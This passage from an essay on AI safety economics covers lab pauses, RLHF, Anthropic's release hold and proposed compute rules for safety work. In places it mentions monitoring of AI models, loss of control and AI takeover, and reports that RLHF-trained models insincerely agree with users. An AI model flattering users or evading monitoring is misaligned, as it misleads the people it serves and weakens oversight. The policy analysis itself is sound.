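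OpenAI also accepted delays. It stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety. Money was a concern at the time. Liu cites reports that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter, and that investors were disappointed by how slowly its revenue was rising compared with Anthropic's.

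Leike had thought that a performance tax of even 10 percent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, and OpenAI was now accepting an overhead twice that size. But this overhead applied to training and internal tests, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it. A lab may tolerate a much larger overhead on its own research than on the product it sells.

In Tsoy's formula, the incidents raised *A*, which reflects how much a lab stands to lose from accidents, while the price *λ* stayed high. OpenAI must have spent more on monitoring, because it began to monitor work that it had not monitored before. This is consistent with a lab responding to danger, but we can't tell from it how OpenAI would respond to a lower price, or whether it would have started monitoring these runs earlier if the overhead had been 1 percent.

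The new restrictions also shifted OpenAI's compute toward other models. After 7 August, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number allocated to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. When safety requirements make one model slower or more expensive to work on, a lab can turn to models with lighter requirements. Whether that lowers the total risk depends on how much less dangerous those models are.

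The restrictions did not keep Astra off the market for long, as OpenAI began to release it in early September. It was the first model the company had rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported. Within about two months, then, OpenAI did more alignment work, spent more on it and released a more dangerous type of system. This could be risk compensation, if OpenAI released Astra only because it had the new safeguards. But OpenAI had built Astra before most of the monitoring was in place and may have intended to release it all along, in which case the safeguards made a planned release safer.

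Outsiders also had to take the company's word for much of this. Liu quotes internet users who asked how anyone could verify that the new safeguards worked. Some suspected safety was an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. METR's visit provided some independent evidence on the monitoring, but not on why OpenAI paused training.

### Human feedback and the race that followed ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, has spread further than any other alignment technique, mostly because it made money. AI raters and reused data later made it cheaper, but OpenAI had good reason to use it even at the original price, because people preferred the models it produced.

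OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022, and Anthropic and Google developed versions that use AI feedback. This is the clearest increase in alignment work of all the cases, but its effect on risk is much more controversial.

Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He did not find the arguments that it had done more harm than good persuasive, though he warned against treating any progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. He told critics who said RLHF had sped up AI development that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He said companies could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers, and could fix many of the obvious problems with cruder methods.

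One reader found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT. The reader thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, helping capability research as much as an extra investment of around $10 billion would have. The reader attributed most of this effect to RLHF, because it was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

That is probably too much credit. ChatGPT ran on a newer model than the original GPT-3, and anyone could use it free in a browser. Developers had been able to use InstructGPT models since early 2022, but no comparable race followed their release.

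The larger disagreement is over what would have happened without the alignment researchers. Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that John Schulman, the reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. If so, alignment research brought the race forward a little but did not cause it. If not, an alignment technique may have drawn billions of dollars into capability research, far more than any lab could have saved by doing alignment more cheaply.

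When alignment gets cheaper, a lab can save at most what it was spending on alignment. The new revenue and investment from a technique that makes a product popular aren't limited to that amount.

RLHF also leaves some important dangers in place. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* collects evidence that larger models trained this way insincerely agree with users, along with the argument that RLHF rewards whatever raters find convincing, even if it is false. A lab could do a hundred times as much RLHF without making its models more honest about things that raters can't check. Market demand therefore encourages labs to do alignment that customers notice, but it gives them less reason to adopt a cheaper test for sabotage, because customers would not notice if a lab left the test out.

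### Anthropic's hold on new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until it improved its misuse classifiers. It had found that the classifiers fell short of "the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026), a reason for delay that connects several of these cases. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed both as voluntary steps, alongside a plan for legislation.

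News reports sometimes conflate this pause on releases with a separate decision to delay training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) both report that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The training delay is provisionally set to end in January, while the hold on releases has no set end date and will last until the classifiers are good enough.

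Ten months earlier, Anthropic had announced classifiers that were harder to break than the first version and cost about one twenty-fourth as much to run. They were apparently still not good enough for the models it had ready in the autumn, which seems to fit Leike's warning that old techniques may not be enough for more capable models. Anthropic therefore needed better classifiers more than cheaper ones. It could have afforded to run its existing classifiers several times over on every request.

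The hold can be read as evidence against risk compensation, because Anthropic is following its safety standard at some disadvantage to itself. It can also be read as evidence for risk compensation, because each improvement in the classifiers will let Anthropic release a more capable model, which makes its products stronger instead of making the public safer. Both readings can be true, and which matters more depends on how strict the standard is.

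As an example with invented numbers, suppose people make 100 serious misuse attempts a year that Anthropic's current model could help with, and the classifiers miss 1 in 10, so 10 succeed. A more capable model could help with 300 such attempts.

| Attempts the classifiers miss | Successes with the current model | Successes with the more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 in 20 | 5 | 15 |
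| 1 in 30 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1 in 60 | 1.7 | 5 |

A lab with no standard would release the more capable model at once, and 30 misuse attempts would succeed. If Anthropic waits until its classifiers miss only 1 in 20 attempts, 15 succeed, which is still more than the 10 that succeeded before the release. If it waits until they miss only 1 in 30, 10 succeed, so the new model's greater capability cancels out the whole benefit of the better classifiers. The public ends up safer than before only if the standard is stricter than 1 in 30. Amodei's phrase implies that the standard rises with capability, but Anthropic does not appear to have published a figure that would show whether it rises fast enough.

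The hold shows that Anthropic has room for risk compensation, like a lab that is holding back in the one-lab model. Better classifiers should therefore make its next release come sooner.

Anthropic was also putting more people on safety. According to Nolan, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic's agents were making alignment research cheaper at the time. But the company had also just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as Ortutay reports, and it was under heavy pressure: safety researchers had broken with it, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Either the money or the pressure could explain the transfers, so they are not clear evidence of backfire.

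The announcement did not seem to hurt Anthropic with investors, as its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day. One day's price is weak evidence, since the essay also covered many other topics and investors may have been reacting to other news. Still, a lab that expects caution to improve its reputation loses less by holding a model back than its lost sales alone would suggest.

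Amodei hopes to use this kind of incentive to influence rivals. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If the same thing happens with release standards, one lab's safety work will lead others to do more, the opposite of crowding out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic can lead on safety this way only while also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages its rivals to do both. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate. So far, the evidence that rivals copy those practices is mostly Amodei's account of recruiting.

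## Proposals to fix the amount of safety work, and the arguments over them

If careful labs can't count on their rivals to copy them, a government could require every lab to do a certain amount of safety work. Amodei now wants legislation for this reason. He argues that a single company that operated unsafely could endanger everyone, even if most others operated safely (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Other proposals would fix a share of compute, a level of risk or a length of time, and they differ in who benefits when alignment becomes cheaper.

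### Where the savings go under each rule

Suppose a lab with 100 units of compute runs 10 safety tests that use 1 unit each. As in the earlier example, its system would have a 4 percent chance of causing serious harm without testing, and every 10 tests halve that chance, so the remaining risk is 2 percent. Now suppose each test uses only half a unit, and the lab keeps the same system and does only as much safety work as the law requires.

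| Rule | Tests | Compute spent on tests | Remaining risk | Compute freed for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the rules below, before the price falls | 10 | 10 | 2% | – |
| At least 10 percent of compute for safety | 20 | 10 | 1% | 0 |
| The same 10 tests for every system | 10 | 5 | 2% | 5 |
| A remaining risk of at most 2 percent | 10 | 5 | 2% | 5 |

The minimum share gives the lab a fixed safety budget, so when alignment gets cheaper, the whole saving goes back into safety work. The required tests and the risk ceiling are fixed standards, so the lab keeps whatever it saves by meeting them more cheaply.

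The results change if the lab can also build a more powerful system, with an untested risk of 8 percent. Under the ceiling, that system needs 20 tests, which now cost no more than the original 10 did, so the lab can release it without spending more on safety, and the public is as safe as before. If the law only requires the 10 tests, the lab can release it with a 4 percent risk. The minimum share pays for 20 tests but doesn't limit what the lab builds, so the lab could release an even more powerful system, with an untested risk of 12 percent and a remaining risk of 3 percent after testing.

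A minimum share fixes how much labs spend on alignment, required tests fix how much alignment work they do, and a risk ceiling fixes how much risk remains. In each case, the other two can still change.

A mandatory waiting period doesn't guarantee any particular amount of safety work. Suppose a lab's 10 tests used to take 90 days and now take 45. Without a rule, the lab could start using the new model to build its successor 45 days sooner. If it has to wait 90 days anyway, it gains nothing by finishing early and may keep testing. But it could also stop after 45 days, or skip the tests, and spend the time preparing its next training run.

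The minimum share has two weaknesses. It only affects labs that would otherwise devote a smaller share of their compute to safety. With a minimum of 4 percent, the lab in the table could still halve its safety compute. The minimum also gives labs less reason to invent tests that use less compute, because a lab at the minimum can't move the compute it saves to other work.

### Minimum shares for safety

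Gan notes that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent, though a budget includes salaries as well as compute, and "ethical use" could cover work that Anthropic doesn't count.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that labs should use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. Labs could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

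The customer minimum lets labs keep earning money. It also stops them from putting all their non-safety compute into capability research, which a safety minimum alone would allow. Labs in Gan's model of a race did this when they had to put 25 percent of their compute into safety.

The project would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, low enough that it would do little harm if labs in effect used all of it for capabilities. The minimum would rise to 25 percent once the arrangements seemed to work. The project's members are confident that strict limits make sense by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about whether to impose them sooner.

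ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ties the minimum to how capable models are. The author, a LessWrong user, wants labs to commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. The index merges many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

ptd derives the 205 by comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from the worst AI attack so far at $3 billion to $6 billion and from Chernobyl at $700 billion, and assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. Going from 169 to 205 is about seven doublings, which would raise the damage to between $440 billion and $880 billion. ptd admits that this is heavily simplified, and that 25 percent would be far too little so close to AI that outperforms top experts, which one forecast puts at 210 on the index.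 ptd hopes that labs might accept a modest commitment, and that it would make stricter ones easier to introduce later.

The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. But builders spend that much because safety standards require certain equipment, not because a law sets the share. If the equipment became cheaper, the share would fall. The comparison therefore supports a demanding standard more than it supports a fixed percentage.

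### Limits on capability research

Dean and Larsen would limit capability research instead and leave labs more choice about the rest. In their example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a lab's compute. The share used to serve customers rises by 32 percentage points, and the shares for misuse classifiers and for research with minimal capability benefits rise by 7 points each. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. They think a year's delay is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to agree on something more lasting.

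Under such a cap, a lab keeps the compute that cheaper alignment frees, but can't use it for capability research once it reaches the limit. It could instead use that compute to serve more customers, then buy more chips with the revenue. Its total compute would grow, and so would the 15 percent it can use for capability research. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests avoiding this with a fixed cap, such as 10 percent of what a lab spent on compute at the end of 2026.

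The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that policymakers first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. Only a lab that crossed this threshold would face incentives to move resources from that research into serving customers and developing applications, or into making automated research safer. A lab that chose the first option might do no extra alignment work.

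### Amodei's plan for legislation

Amodei's November plan sets no minimum share for safety. It has five parts:

- Labs would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside a lab, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
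- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier lab with roughly the access of an employee.
- For a time after its development, a much more capable model could not help to build future frontier models.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The waiting period in the fourth part would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept this wait throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and the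 first generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

Lifland's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay in training will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. A rule that fixes how long one step takes may have little effect if a lab can work on other steps in the meantime.

If the price of alignment halved under Amodei's plan, labs would pass the required tests for half the money and could keep the difference. The waiting period would stop them from using faster testing to speed up their research, but it wouldn't stop them from releasing a model to customers sooner.

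Liability might lead labs to spend some of the savings from cheaper alignment on more safety work. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. A lab would then have a reason to go beyond the required tests when extra tests cost little, much as it would under a pollution charge. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital, and both think it is not enough on its own.

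Such a law could be a long way off. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. There is also little agreement on what slowing AI down would involve. Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the idea is easy to support, but any of the flawed ways of doing it is much harder to defend. He warns that policymakers will choose a flawed version if nobody works out a better one beforehand.

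### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

If a law raises safety's share of compute, another use has to shrink. Gan's allocation model starts from the earlier reference case of 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe during the 18-month takeoff period, but can't take more than a set amount of service from customers or delay any capability by more than 12 months.

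A lab can take compute from customers for safety research without changing when its new models arrive. Taking the same amount from capability research supports just as much safety research but also slows the lab down. This gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new model arrives, although the lab also spends longer running each dangerous model. Customers wait longer for better models, and for the compute that the lab can give them once it no longer needs capability research.

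How much customers lose by waiting determines whether taking compute from them or from capability research removes more danger for the same loss of service. In the baseline case, taking it from customers removes more danger if they will get more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the 18 months. Below that share, taking it from capability research removes more.

Suppose safety research keeps its 5 percent of compute afterwards. If all the compute from capability research can serve customers at once, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent. Finishing on time is then valuable enough that customers do better by giving up some service now. If none of it can, perhaps because the lab built its data centres for training, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose little by waiting, so capability research should give up some compute too.

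The threshold depends on the regulator's ambitions. With three times the baseline limit on lost service, it rises to 106.5 percent. No share can exceed 100 percent, so capability research is then always the cheaper source of compute. The answer also depends on how much of its compute the lab already puts into research. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a lab that puts most of its compute into research loses relatively little speed by giving some up. Once research takes more than about 64 percent of the lab's compute, customers lose less if the compute for safety comes from there, even when everything used for research could later serve them. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

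In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of their service over the period. The lab does much of the extra safety work early, because early work protects every later model and customers value compute more later, when the models are better. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. In a version where the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

These numbers, like those in Gan's race model, come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real chance of a catastrophe. Comparisons within the scenario are more informative. For instance, letting the regulator also cut capability research would lower the 51 percent by less than one percentage point at that level of lost service.

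### Measuring inputs or outcomes

Minimum shares for safety research and caps on capability research regulate the inputs to AI development, while risk ceilings regulate the resulting risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains why the choice between them depends on how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. If regulators fix the shares of compute, they also fix when new models arrive, and the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. If they fix the risk, the length of the delay depends on that productivity instead.

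In Gan's scenario, without any safety research the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take at least 17.2 months with all of the lab's compute, or 8.6 months if alignment work became twice as productive. Under a ceiling, the lab could use that gain to finish sooner, while under fixed shares the dates would stay the same and the whole gain would go into lower risk. If the work were half as productive, the lab would need more than 34 months. The scenario allows 30, so no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

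The AI Futures Project gives the example of a ceiling that limits each company to an existential risk of 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. It concedes that this limit is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Even so, the project's best guess in August was that a ceiling would be the ideal rule if regulators could run it well. A constant limit on research compute gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is least valuable. Unlike a ceiling, it also doesn't reward a lab for withdrawing a model it has caught misbehaving, or for choosing a safer design that needs ten times the compute.

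By the end of November, Westover had argued on the project's own blog against relying on risk assessments for now, because no one yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Labs and investors will also press for approval, so assessors are likely to officially approve dangerous models. Westover compared waiting for evidence of danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even perfect assessments of each deployment would miss some dangers, because thieves could steal a lab's methods before the lab had deployed anything.

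Amodei prefers to block models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland favours caps on research compute instead, but still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge the risks of their own products.

For now, regulating inputs looks better than regulating risk, because a lab can dispute an assessor's estimate of risk more easily than a count of chips. Regulating inputs may also be better for research that takes years to produce results. The AI Futures Project worries that a monthly ceiling on risk would lead labs to fund whatever lowers that month's risk and neglect long-run alignment research. But a required minimum share for safety work would do little if labs could choose what to count towards it.

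### Relabelling capability research as safety research

When a lab must spend a minimum share on safety, cheaper alignment gives it more reason to pass off capability research as safety research. In the first example, after the price fell, the lab had to spend 5 more units on safety than its original tests required, and it would probably have preferred to spend them on a better model.

The AI Futures Project proposes to fix this by making labs publish the code and results produced with this compute. A lab that used it for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its rivals. Auditors would mainly have to check that the lab had published its work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

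If safety research is published, a lab may keep its most advanced code out of safety experiments so that competitors can't copy it, and the experiments would then reveal less about its real systems. The project would therefore allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals how a model is built. Alternatively, auditors could judge whether research counts as safety and estimate how much the lab would gain from any capability insights. Either way, outsiders would need extensive access to the lab.

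Even genuine safety research can advance capabilities. The project assumes, without measuring it, that its 25 percent for safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on capability research. A lab limited to 5 percent for capability research would then progress as if it had 10 percent.

Another loophole is that a lab could pay an outside company to generate training data with the lab's model and then buy the data back, and the compute would count as serving a customer. The project would ban labs from buying outside AI-generated data and from training on customer data.

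### How much compute safety research can use well

In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that has not slowed down, research with minimal capability benefits takes 4 percent of compute. A 25 percent minimum would multiply that by about six. If the lab's total compute also quadrupled in a year, safety research would get 25 times as much compute, and if each experiment then needed half as much, the lab could run 50 times as many. There may not be that many good experiments. If the lab in the first example had only 15 tests worth running, a minimum share would force it to use a quarter of its safety compute on tests that weren't worth running.

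Labs could use some of the extra compute without new research ideas, for instance by running better monitors on their agents. AI agents could also work through the backlog of research ideas at Anthropic. A lab could donate any leftover compute to outside groups. Starting at 5 percent would give everyone time to find out how much compute the field can use productively.

Increasing safety's share will probably still bring diminishing returns. Gan's scenario assumes that doubling the share less than doubles how fast researchers learn. If the rule is meant only to improve alignment research, compute spent on pointless tests is a waste. That waste matters less if the rule is also meant to slow AI development, because the lab can't use that compute for capability research.

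### Whether the rules protect incumbents

*Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), from the conservative news site The Patriot Post, asks who would benefit most from the rules Amodei proposes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has already brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

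Some rules would favour large labs, intentionally or not. If risk assessments and resident evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take up 0.5 percent of a $10 billion budget but 10 percent of a $500 million one. A minimum share avoids this problem because the amount required grows with the lab. But a new company with few customers would struggle to meet a requirement to use 70 percent of its compute to serve them.

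Capping the share of compute that labs put into capability research can also protect the leader, because a challenger can no longer catch up by putting in a larger share. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and puts half into capability research, while a challenger has 40 units and puts in 90 percent. The challenger uses 36 units for research and the leader uses 50. If both are capped at 15 percent, the challenger uses 6 units and the leader uses 15.

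On the other hand, rules for frontier models don't apply to smaller companies until they approach the frontier, and a waiting period delays the leader and gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei also opposes letting a federal law override most state safety laws, although a company that mainly wanted protection would probably prefer a single federal standard. The AI Futures Project, which does not sell AI models, also wants limits, and much stricter ones than Amodei does.

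Risk assessments rely so heavily on judgement that Westover worries about another form of capture, in which regulators could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a government can't easily use fixed shares to punish a company it dislikes, and that if an official lets a favoured lab exceed its limit, the breach is easier to prove than bias in a risk assessment.
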